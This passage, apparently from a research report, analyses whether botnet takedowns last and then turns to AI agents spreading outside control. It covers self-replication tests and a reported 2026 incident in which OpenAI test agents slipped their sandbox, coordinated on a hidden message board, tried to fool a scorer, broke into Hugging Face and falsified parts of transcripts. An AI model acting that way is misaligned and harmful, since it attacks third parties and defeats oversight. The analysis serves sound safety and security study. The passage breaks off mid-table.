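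Conficker's signature check limited what the new owners could do. With a botnet that accepts unsigned commands, the same mistake could give them control of every remaining bot. Alowaisheq and colleagues found no industry-wide rules on how long to hold a domain or when to release it, and recommended monitoring its traffic until bots stop contacting it.

### Which takedowns lasted?

A preliminary list of 19 takedown efforts from 2008 to 2014 gives some support to legal action. Most of the successful efforts had a substantial legal component; the exceptions were Pushdo, Kelihos, Lethic and Storm. But the list mixes single botnets with whole malware families, one of which, Citadel, covers 1,462 botnets. Courts also tend to get involved when a large company or police force has spent months preparing, so the preparation may explain the success.

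Observers can also judge a takedown successful too early. In August 2010, defenders shut down 20 of Pushdo's 30 command servers. The following April, eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011) said it was safe to call Pushdo inactive, but the botnet revived in 2013. The same review describes two botnets, Harnig and Swizzor, that became inactive although nobody had seized their servers. Some botnets that stay inactive after a takedown might therefore have stopped without one.

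Arrest seems the most plausible explanation for lasting success, as the history of Kelihos suggests. Mega-D, a spam botnet, also appears to have ended after the FBI arrested Oleg Nikolaenko in 2010. A comparison of ten well-known cases is less encouraging:

| | Stayed down, as far as is known | Returned, or continued in other hands |
|---|---|---|
| Main operator or authors caught | Kelihos (2017), Mega-D | Bredolab, Mirai |
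| Main operator not caught at the time | Coreflood, Necurs | TrickBot, Emotet, Qakbot, DanaBot |

Half of the botnets in the top row stayed down, compared with a third in the bottom row. If arrests made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in favour of arrest about 55 percent of the time. The cases also aren't a random sample, and they aren't all independent, because TrickBot and Emotet helped each other survive.

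Bredolab and Mirai probably outlasted the arrests because other people already had the code. This explanation fits all four cases in the top row, but it comes from those same cases, so it needs testing on others.

Many operators can't be arrested because nobody has identified them. Microsoft won its Waledac lawsuit against unknown defendants, and two months after the Coreflood takedown the FBI still didn't know who the defendants in that case were. Others have been identified, but police can't get to them. Qakbot's alleged leader is believed to be in Russia, which doesn't extradite its own citizens, and in May 2025 Germany planned to put 18 such suspects from Endgame on the EU's Most Wanted list.

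An arrest warrant stays in force for years and makes travel dangerous for a suspect at large. Police caught the Bredolab suspect at an airport. But an operator who stays in his own country may lose only servers, domains and some money, which he can replace. His own government could arrest him, as Russia did with Dyre's operators, but TrickBot still took Dyre's place.

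## Do other criminals fill the gap after a takedown?

Other criminals often fill the gap, at least partly. Total crime has usually recovered within weeks or months of the takedowns that researchers have measured. Spam took four months to return to its old level after a hosting company went offline in 2008. Attacks on websites took about six weeks to recover after police seized 48 attack-for-hire services in 2022, even though many of those services never reopened.

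### One botnet and the total harm

In criminology, displacement means that offenders or their customers respond to police action by moving to other services, methods or places. Deterrence means that people stop offending, or never start, because they fear the consequences. Diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, means that crime also falls among services the police didn't act against, for example because their operators expect to be next.

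These effects can make the fate of one botnet a poor guide to total harm. Suppose a botnet that sends 30 percent of all spam disappears for good. If rivals take over 80 percent of its business, total spam falls by only 6 percent. If a takedown removes a share R of all activity and other criminals replace a fraction d of that, the total falls by R(1 − d). Deterrence and diffusion of benefits make the fall larger. Looking only at whether a botnet survived can also understate a takedown's effect, since a botnet that comes back at a fifth of its former size may do much less damage.

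Measuring displacement therefore requires data on the whole market and an estimate of what would have happened without the takedown. Comparing the weeks before and after isn't enough if activity was already rising or falling, or if it always drops at that time of year.

### Spam after the McColo disconnection

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the operators of six major botnets, according to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009). On 11 November 2008, its two internet providers cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. The computers in the botnets were still infected, and when McColo regained a connection for a few hours, Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, saw them sending spam again.

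Reported drops in spam ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus saw a fall of about 60 percent and suspected that the lowest figures came from companies that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. Clayton studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, where one filter rejected e-mail to addresses that didn't exist. The filter had stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the disconnection, but only about 50,000 a day afterward. Part of the drop was therefore in spam that nobody would have received anyway.

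Spam began to rise again after two weeks and was back at its old level in the second half of March 2009, according to Google figures in *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). *Spam Levels Rising After McColo Shutdown* (Duncan) also cites Google, reporting a rise of 156 percent since November. That is consistent with a full recovery, because a 60 percent drop followed by a 156 percent rise gives 102 percent of the original volume. Newer botnets such as Waledac were growing in the meantime, so new capacity may have replaced some of the old. The figures don't show how much of the recovery came from new botnets and how much from old ones that had found new servers.

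The disconnection still prevented about six weeks' worth of normal spam, if spam stayed 60 percent lower for two weeks and then rose steadily for three and a half months. This estimate assumes that the volume would otherwise have stayed level.

Other hosts recovered much faster. In March 2010, a provider called AS Troyak went offline and took 68 Zeus command servers with it. *Huge 'botnet' amputated, but criminals reconnect* (Robertson, 2010) reports that AS Troyak was back online through another company in less than a day. Traffic to the servers had jumped the weekend before, which suggests that the criminals expected the shutdown and were already moving their bots.

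### Two waves against attack-for-hire websites

The best study of displacement concerns booters, websites that charge customers as little as a few dollars a month to knock targets offline by flooding them with traffic. Some booters use botnets. Many instead use reflection, in which the attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. Most of these attacks last only five or ten minutes, and typical targets include online games and school exams.

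On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. A second wave of seizures followed on 5 May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines both waves. The researchers had helped police test and rank the booters beforehand, and they hosted the warning page that the seized domains led to. This gave them unusually good data, but it also means they were not outside observers.

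| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time until return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |

Most operators who returned registered a similar domain name with a different ending. By the second wave, they could reopen much faster once they had a new domain, and fewer used American registrars.

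Their customers were slower to follow. Before the first wave, the seized sites had 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. The replacements settled at roughly 5,000, and the study estimates the loss at 80 to 90 percent. The earlier figures come from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, because the researchers could log visits only after the seizure. Similarweb's estimates were lower than the logged counts but tracked them fairly closely (correlation 0.81).

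### Did the number of attacks fall?

Vu and colleagues measured attacks with four datasets because each is incomplete. Hopscotch and AmpPot are networks of decoy servers that record attempts to use them for reflection, so they don't capture other kinds of attack. NETSCOUT, a company that protects networks, sees more types but shares only alerts of at least medium severity, which many short booter attacks don't trigger. The fourth dataset came from the booters' own websites, where about three quarters of booters publish the number of attacks they have carried out. The team copied these counters every Monday. Operators have a reason to exaggerate the numbers, although a sudden jump would be easy to notice.

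The team fitted a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce, to two years of weekly data. In simplified form it is

ln(expected attacks) = a + b · t + s(month) + c · takedown

Here b is the trend over time t, s(month) is the usual level for that month, and "takedown" is 1 during the weeks when the effect lasted and 0 otherwise. The takedown then changes the number of attacks by a factor of e^c. For Hopscotch, c was −0.4991, which gives 0.61, or 39 percent fewer attacks than the trend and season would predict. Converting the other published coefficients in the same way gives these results:

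| Dataset | Change after the first wave | 95% confidence interval | Change at Christmas 2021, with no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | −39% | −62% to −3% | −37% |
| AmpPot | −43% | −63% to −13% | +24%, not significant |
| NETSCOUT, attacks using UDP | −16% | −26% to −4% | −18% |
| Booters' own counters | −13% | −20% to −5% | −9%, not significant |

UDP is the internet protocol that makes reflection possible. Attacks over TCP, which booters use less, showed no significant change in the model. According to the study's summary, the first wave cut attacks by 20 to 40 percent. Attacks returned to normal within about six weeks, and in the Hopscotch data they then rose above their earlier level.

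Even this short effect may be overstated. In two of the datasets, attacks dropped about as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. With only two Decembers in the data, the model can't cleanly separate a holiday dip from the effect of the seizures. Vu and colleagues think the takedown contributed to the 2022 drop, since attacks fell significantly in all four datasets that year and in only two in 2021. But they treat the measured effect as an upper bound.

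The second wave had no significant effect in any dataset. The decoy server data are too noisy to rule out an effect, and AmpPot's best estimate was a drop of 33 percent. The other two datasets are more informative. The confidence interval for the booters' own counters runs from 9 percent fewer attacks to 9 percent more, so a fall as large as 20 percent is unlikely.

### Why attacks recovered when visitors didn't

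The seized booters permanently lost most of their visitors, but the number of attacks recovered, so other services probably carried out attacks in their place. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves but didn't grow faster than before. According to Vu and colleagues, the recovery came from small new booters, none of which gained a large share of the market. After an earlier takedown in December 2018, attacks recovered in about the same time, but a large surviving booter absorbed many of the customers.

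Customers had little trouble finding alternatives. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other, which suggests that many people already knew several booters. Web visits are a poor measure of attacks because some customers order attacks automatically through software. One such customer was still sending requests to a seized booter months later, apparently unaware that it was gone.

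Police action had some deterrent effect, but it did not keep the number of attacks down for long. A few booters closed voluntarily before the first wave, and 23 of the 48 seized services never reopened. One operator wrote that his illegal income was "risky and unsustainable". Britain's National Crime Agency had also set up fake booters, and it later warned the people who registered that they were breaking the law. On Hack Forums, a site popular among beginners, claims that booters were legal or that the police ignored them became much rarer.

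### How three malware networks reacted

A takedown can also displace criminals without putting them out of business. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tracked three malware families through 2015 and 2016, using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's products. The study looked for displacement, adaptation (offenders as a group gradually discover new opportunities) and defiance (offenders respond by committing more crime).

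| Malware | Action against it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Dridex, which stole banking passwords | Sinkhole and cleanup, October to December 2015 | Activity grew until the end of February 2016, with many more servers in the US, then declined |
| Dorkbot, a worm that installed other malware | Sinkhole and server seizure, December 2015 | A short drop in network activity, with no visible long-term effect |
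| Upatre, the loader that installed Dyre | Arrests of Dyre's operators, November 2015 | A sharp drop within weeks, then a move to Russian domains and different loaders from April 2016 |

Dridex may have grown for practical reasons rather than out of defiance, even though its operators added servers in the country that was leading the action against them. The sinkhole may have affected only the servers that controlled the bots, while other servers went on distributing the malware. The operators may also have been trying to replace bots they had lost.

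The evidence can't settle whether other criminals fill the gap. The records cover one day a week and start on 1 October 2015, eight days before the Dridex sinkhole, so there is hardly any earlier activity to compare with. Ife and colleagues say they can only speculate about causes. They could see operators moving to new servers, but they couldn't see rivals taking over those operators' business, and that kind of displacement matters most for total harm.

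They also cite a 2015 study by Benjamin Edwards and others that modelled the spam from each internet provider before and after a series of takedowns. Most effects had nearly vanished after six weeks, much as with the booters, though the effects of takedowns that included a seizure lasted longest. Some takedowns also reduced spam in other regions, but others were followed by increases there, so diffusion of benefits and displacement both seem to occur.

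### Who took over from Lumma?

Lumma was an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and login cookies from a computer. Its developers rented it to other criminals, who sold the stolen data in packages called logs. In the last quarter of 2024, Lumma accounted for almost 92 percent of alerts about new logs on Russian Market, a large criminal marketplace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Acreed Emerges as Dominant Infostealer Threat Following Lumma Takedown* reports this figure from the security company ReliaQuest. In May 2025, Microsoft and several governments seized about 2,300 of Lumma's domains.

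Within two weeks, news reports named a successor, Acreed. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that it already led the market, whereas The Record's *Acreed infostealer poised to replace Lumma after global crackdown* said only that researchers expected it to. The counts published later disagree widely:

| Source of the count | Acreed logs on criminal markets |
|---|---|
| Bitsight | 50 in April 2025, 864 in May, over 118,000 in June |
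| Flashpoint | Over 19,000 from January to late July 2025, against over 175,000 for Lumma |

Bitsight's figures come from *The Rise of Acreed Infostealer in the Post-LummaC2 Threat Landscape* (Stevens), and Flashpoint's come from *Lumma Persists and Acreed Rises Following Law Enforcement Actions* (Kosak, 2025). Flashpoint's are easier to believe. Rapid7, another security company, counted just over 180,000 logs from all infostealers on Russian Market in the first half of 2025. Bitsight's figure for June alone is almost two thirds of that total, though Bitsight may have counted other markets or something other than whole logs.

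Acreed's rise is also weak evidence of what Lumma's customers did. Kosak found that a single account was selling all the Acreed logs on Russian Market, and that this seller had previously sold mostly Lumma logs. Nobody seemed to be renting Acreed out. One large supplier had changed tools, starting in February, three months before the takedown.

Vidar, an older infostealer, seems to have gained more in the long run. *Chaos is a ladder* (2026), by the French security company Intrinsec, describes how Vidar became the leading infostealer after police action against its competitors Lumma and Rhadamanthys. Intrinsec also credits a new version of Vidar and its partnerships with Telegram channels that distribute stolen data (*New release*), so the takedowns weren't the only reason. Recorded Future (2025) found that several of Lumma's customers were already using Vidar and other infostealers alongside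 it, partly as insurance against police action, so switching was easy.

Lumma itself recovered quickly at first, but then someone published the supposed names of its operators. TrendAI's *The Impact of Water Kurita Lumma Stealer Doxxing* suggests that criminal rivals may have been responsible, and that the exposure could cost Lumma its customers' trust even if the details were wrong. ESET detected Lumma fewer than 9,000 times in the second half of 2025, down 86 percent from over 60,000 in the first. The seizure and the exposure both happened in 2025, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

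In the first half of 2026, Vidar, StealC and Lumma were the three most common infostealers by number of infected devices, though Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts clones such as Remus as part of Lumma. This ranking doesn't give their market shares. Flashpoint recorded 7.4 million infected devices in those six months, 27 percent more than in the previous six, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*. The takedown may have slowed this growth, but it evidently did not leave a lasting gap in the supply of stolen passwords.

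### Where did Qakbot's customers go?

After the August 2023 takedown, the Qakbot group moved on to other malware and methods. The loaders IcedID, Pikabot and SmokeLoader were important enough for police to target in May 2024. Neither fact shows which loaders Qakbot's customers chose or how many customers each loader gained.

Later figures don't show whether other loaders filled the gap Qakbot left. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes a still-volatile loader market with new products such as CastleLoader. ESET's detections of CloudEyE, a loader that criminals can rent, rose almost thirtyfold in the second half of 2025. By then police had acted against at least ten other loaders and infostealers, so nobody could attribute this growth to Qakbot's absence two years earlier.

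### When does a gap refill quickly?

Starting a booter can be easy. It takes a website and a source of attack traffic, which the operator can rent from another booter. Ten suppliers received 97 percent of the automated requests on the seized domains. Many operators had been customers first, so they already knew the business. Mirai's published code made it easier to start a botnet in much the same way.

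Other criminals also fill the gap faster when customers are ready to switch. Lumma's customers already had other infostealers installed, and many booter users knew several sites. But after McColo, spammers who had lost their botnets needed new servers or new bots, and recovery took months.

Other criminals fill the gap more slowly when a takedown removes something they all need. Microsoft's change to Office macros hurt Emotet and its rivals alike, so customers couldn't get the same service elsewhere. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts belonging to booters, and their income dropped considerably, though they later switched to cryptocurrency. Arresting a developer with scarce skills should have a similar effect, but the Dyre arrests show that this can fail if somebody else has the code and knows how to use it.

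Criminals also can't replace trust quickly. In *How to Disrupt a Market*, Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026) tested this in an online experiment with 392 people. Each market had three sellers and four buyers, who traded for 20 rounds. Sellers could lie about the quality of their goods, and buyers rated them afterwards. In some markets, each purchase had a 20 percent chance of never arriving, and the buyer couldn't tell whether the seller was to blame.

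These failed deliveries made the markets 70 percent less efficient, meaning that participants realised far less of the possible gains from trade. Sellers earned 63 percent less, partly because buyers became reluctant to buy. Replacing 20 percent of the ratings with random ones had no effect, perhaps because buyers relied on their own experience with a seller.

Failed deliveries also helped the largest seller, whose market share was 59 percent, compared with 41 percent in undisturbed markets. A seller with one sale in a round had a 20 percent chance of disappointing every customer, while a seller with two had a 4 percent chance (0.2²). Police might therefore weaken a market while strengthening its leader, although a dominant seller is easier to watch.

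The experiment suggests that unreliable service can do more damage than a bad reputation score. It can't show whether others would fill a gap, because no new sellers could enter and the buyers couldn't buy elsewhere. The participants were also ordinary people recruited online, with less to gain or lose than criminals.

### The case for repeated disruption

How much repeated takedowns reduce crime depends on how long each one works and how often police can repeat it. If a takedown reduces crime by a share e for T weeks, and police repeat it every P weeks, the average reduction is e · T/P, as long as T is shorter than P. The two waves against booters were about 20 weeks apart. If each wave reduced crime by 30 percent for six weeks, the average reduction would be 9 percent. If the second wave achieved nothing, the average over 40 weeks would be 4.5 percent. To maintain the full 30 percent reduction,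 police would need eight or nine waves a year, each as effective as the first.

The second wave is the main reason to doubt that they could do this. Almost half of the targeted operators gave up after the first wave, but none did after the second. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns mainly drive out less committed operators, or that wearing down the others takes more waves. Those who stay also learn to reopen faster. After the McColo shutdown, Google's researchers similarly thought spammers were building more robust botnets.

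Takedowns may also do damage that attack counts miss. Flare's *State of the Dark Web in 2026* argues that seizing XSS, a Russian-language criminal forum, was worthwhile because it split the community and eroded trust, even though the forum came back under new management. Flare sells monitoring of such forums, and this effect is hard to measure, but the booters' loss of visitors is consistent with it. Vu and colleagues would already count it as a success if only skilled people could carry out attacks for hire.

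Timing might also help. Police usually act against booters in December because they expect more attacks on games over the holidays. The attack data only weakly support this choice, since attacks often dip around Christmas anyway.

Police can also keep up disruption without repeated seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters, warning them that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stayed level for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, so a general decline in demand is an unlikely explanation. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

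## What have AI agents shown they can do in spreading or acting outside control?

In every botnet described so far, people wrote the malware and usually chose its targets. An AI agent decides its next step itself, so a population of agents might be able to spread and recover from a takedown without an operator. As of late November 2026, there is no confirmed case of this. But in laboratory tests, agents have broken into weakly protected computers and got copies of AI models running there. In July 2026, about 700 agents attacked a real company, though they ran on their developer's computers.

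The evidence comes from tests of single skills, laboratory demonstrations of the whole sequence of steps, and real incidents. A model may pass many single-skill tests and still fail at the whole sequence, and success in a laboratory is weak evidence that a model would succeed against defended computers.

### Tests of single skills

The best-known tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, divided autonomous replication into four areas:

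| Area | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider |
| Copying out the model weights, the file of learned numbers needed to run a model | Move weights to another server despite security measures |
| Replicating onto other computers | Start a copy that can itself start another copy |
| Persisting there for a long time | Set up a channel for sending commands |

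Black and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 such tasks. The models succeeded at many components of self-replication, but the team concluded that no model posed a credible threat of replicating itself at the time.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models' success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. But AISI describes the tasks as simplified, and it considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Its results for the leading models date from the third quarter of 2025, so they don't cover 2026 models.

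If replication requires success in all four areas, a model with an independent 60 percent chance in each would replicate only about 13 percent of the time (0.6^4). If it can try each step three times, its chance per step rises to 94 percent (1 − 0.4^3), and its chance of completing all four rises to 77 percent. These calculations assume that failures are random, but a model may fail the same task every time. Retrying also gives defenders more chances to notice the agent.

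### Whole sequences in the laboratory

In May 2026, the US group Palisade Research had AI models break into test computers and launch working copies of a model on them, with success rates of up to 81 percent, as Min reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*.

Outside experts objected that the targets were too easy, since Palisade had planted the security flaws. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared many such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected the results to look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

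Model size is another obstacle. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a weight file of about 119 gigabytes. Copying it at 100 megabits per second would take more than two and a half hours, and O'Reilly thought so much traffic would expose an intruder. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* adds that a real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful graphics processors by itself. Such machines are much scarcer than the cameras and routers that Mirai infected, which limits where an escaped model could run.

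The 81 percent success rate was for Claude Opus 4.6, which installed Alibaba's Qwen model instead of copying itself because Claude's weights aren't public. The Qwen models did copy themselves, succeeding in 19 and 33 percent of attempts. But the 33 percent result came from the smaller model, which ran on a single high-end graphics processor, so the objection about size may not hold for long.

Palisade also published a simulation in which Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The number of copies would double about every 53 minutes, faster than Mirai's early average of 75 minutes. But the simulation assumes an unlimited supply of weak machines, and Palisade presents the number as an upper limit.

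Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports the success rate of each step in another experiment. The agent found a vulnerability about 80 percent of the time, exploited it in 53 percent of those cases, and then replicated in 88 percent of the cases where the exploit worked, using ready-made tools for the last step. The overall success rate was therefore about 37 percent (0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88).

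If 37 percent of attacks succeed, the population's growth depends on how many machines each copy can attack before somebody removes it. With two attempts, a copy leaves 0.74 new copies on average, and the population dies out. With three, it leaves 1.11, and the population grows. Faster detection could therefore stop the spread even if the success rate stayed the same.

The most recent experiments concern much weaker hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested at Anthropic whether small models could spread across household devices such as cheap Android TV boxes, the kind of device used by the NetNut proxy network. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (learned numbers) could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and models stronger than it completed the whole sequence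 in simplified tests.

In the tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware, which weakens the argument that AI models need scarce hardware. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a model of that size takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of the file that worried O'Reilly.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported this as a warning that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by then. That goes further than the study, because GLM-5.2 succeeded only in simplified tests. The two researchers say self-replication by small models might follow "soon after".

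They also expect such a population to grow slowly, taking days to double. If it doubled every three days, it would take two months to grow from one machine to a million, compared with three hours at Blaster's initial rate. Slower growth would give defenders more time to respond, but it might also give them less reason to notice the spread.

An AI-driven worm might be harder to stop with a patch. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* (Mogensen, 2026) reported on a prototype in June, and TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* describes tests in which experimental worms looked for a different weakness in each device. A single patch kept out Conficker A, but a worm that can use many flaws could still enter a computer after its owner had fixed one of them.

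### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known incident began as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be persistent. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet.

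The agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack.

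Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to find out how the scorer worked. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither explanation involves a wish to survive or spread.

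The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Anthropic's models had also compromised real systems during tests, but for a different reason. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test environment connected. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise.

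### Who noticed, and when?

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over a shared internal service, and take it offline |
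| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and stops the test |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise that its own agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack. OpenAI made the connection partly by chance. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that they no longer worked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.

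OpenAI had seen warning signs almost eight weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so detection wasn't the main problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't grasp the importance of the message board in early July.

Almost all of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company detected or investigated the incident, and they had not seen its report before publication. Their own findings are also limited because they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis of over a thousand long transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale.

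A court may eventually examine OpenAI's account. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that California's attorney general sued the company in November, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about AI safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

### What stopped the agents?

The attack on Hugging Face had died down a week before OpenAI responded on 20 July, so OpenAI's response did not end it. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face's own response may have helped, but it's unclear how much.

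On 5 July, OpenAI took action that resembled a botnet takedown. It took offline the service that the agents had used to communicate and revoked their credentials. Three days later, agents had built a new message board. OpenAI had restarted the tests in the meantime, so it had removed a channel but not the agents or their reason to use one. It had also trained the research model while the earlier message board was in use, which may have made the model more likely to look for another.

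Shutting down the most active agent probably wouldn't have been enough either. It coordinated much of the work, but even while it was active, it sent only about a tenth of the assignments on the message board, and other agents handed out tasks of their own.

The agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could shut them all down, which made them much easier to stop than a botnet. They ran commands on 41 Hugging Face "workers", the parts of its system that process datasets, and used a small program there to fetch further instructions. The agents acted like a botnet's operators, with Hugging Face's machines as the bots.

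Even so, OpenAI needed nine days after linking its agents to the attack to finish the shutdown on its own computers, where it could look up what was running. In the first hours of 20 July, it closed 311 areas that the agents used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down and had locked away the weights. It then found one more version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

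Material that agents left behind was a separate risk. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found files from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. This didn't require the first group of agents to be running, much as criminals could use Retadup's old infections years after its original operators had lost them.

### Criminal software that calls on language models

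Criminals have also begun to use software that calls language models while it runs. The main evidence is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's researchers found a system called exploit_agent on a server its operator had left exposed. The system used several language models to look for flaws in popular web applications, write attack code and launch it. Google had not previously seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without a person involved.

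A person still had to set up exploit_agent and give it access to the models. The operator seemed interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education websites, and a note in the settings described the project as a pilot. The server held data stolen from victims, but the operator could have obtained it with the ordinary password-guessing tools also stored there, so the data doesn't prove that the AI-written attacks worked. Exploit_agent ran on the attacker's side and did not spread between victims' computers like a worm.

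Other attackers use AI tools that anyone can download. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had used a tool called ARTEX since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that one attacker used a modified version of another tool, PentAGI, to probe many Asian organisations for weaknesses. Google's researchers think such tools currently "trade stealth for velocity", which makes them easier to catch.

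Software that relies on a commercial model stops working properly when it loses access to its account, just as a simple botnet fails when police seize its only server. One botnet used leaked credentials to send millions of requests to language models in about 24 hours, until the credentials were revoked. But stolen access is easy to replace. Google describes underground shops that resell it for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Exploit_agent could also use models on local machines, which have no account that a provider could close.

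### Has any AI population sustained itself?

As of late November 2026, no source has confirmed a population of AI agents that kept itself running outside its developer's control. TecnoAndroid wrote on 17 November that AI worms were still experiments and that nobody had observed them in the field. O'Reilly had said in May that, as far as he knew, nobody had used a language model on local machines to spread malware in the wild. Neither had searched systematically.

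The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that no large population of AI agents is spreading outside control. Scanning exposed Conficker and Mirai within hours, and agents that rely on a commercial model leave records with its provider. A few copies that run on their own weights and scan very little might avoid both kinds of detection. Starting from one copy and doubling every three days, there would be only about a thousand after a month.

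## Where does the comparison between botnets and AI agents hold, and where does it fail?

Nobody has yet had to remove a self-sustaining population of AI agents, so predictions of how hard it would be rely heavily on botnets. The comparison holds fairly well for the machines, because agents would benefit from neglected computers and inattentive owners, as Conficker did. It holds less well for the software, because an agent could change its methods in ways no botnet could, but would also need a large model and powerful processors, or a company that rents these out.

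### The argument from analogy

Conficker has no aims and can't learn, and its operators seem to have abandoned it in 2009, yet perhaps half a million computers still had it ten years later. One argument is that if software this simple has been so hard to remove, software that can detect a takedown and plan around it should be even harder.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that AI agents that armed forces might build for cyberattacks would probably do more damage than earlier worms. Two worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion in damage although neither could adapt. An AI agent could read a computer's responses, adjust its attack and choose the next target. Once it had copies in many networks, seizing one machine would leave the other copies running, and they could make more.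 Defenders would have to find every copy, and with billions of vulnerable devices online, they might never be certain they had.

This conclusion follows only if agents share the features that kept botnets alive. Conficker lasted for years partly because hardly anyone noticed it or thought it dangerous, so its survival doesn't show that it could withstand a determined attempt to remove it. An agent's abilities would help it against determined defenders, but its need for computing power would make it harder to overlook.

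WannaCry is also a better example of damage than of persistence. On the first day of the outbreak, a researcher registered a web address he had found in its code, and copies that could reach the address stopped spreading. Botnets that survived are not a fair sample of all botnets, since Coreflood and Necurs mostly disappeared.

### Populations with and without an operator

A botnet can keep running after its operators leave, but it stops improving. Conficker, which nobody maintained, went on copying itself but found no new ways into computers. Emotet came back because people changed its encryption, kept its stolen e-mails and had a partner who could install it.

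A population of capable agents might not have this limit:

| Population | Who changes its methods? | Likely effect of arresting the operator |
|---|---|---|
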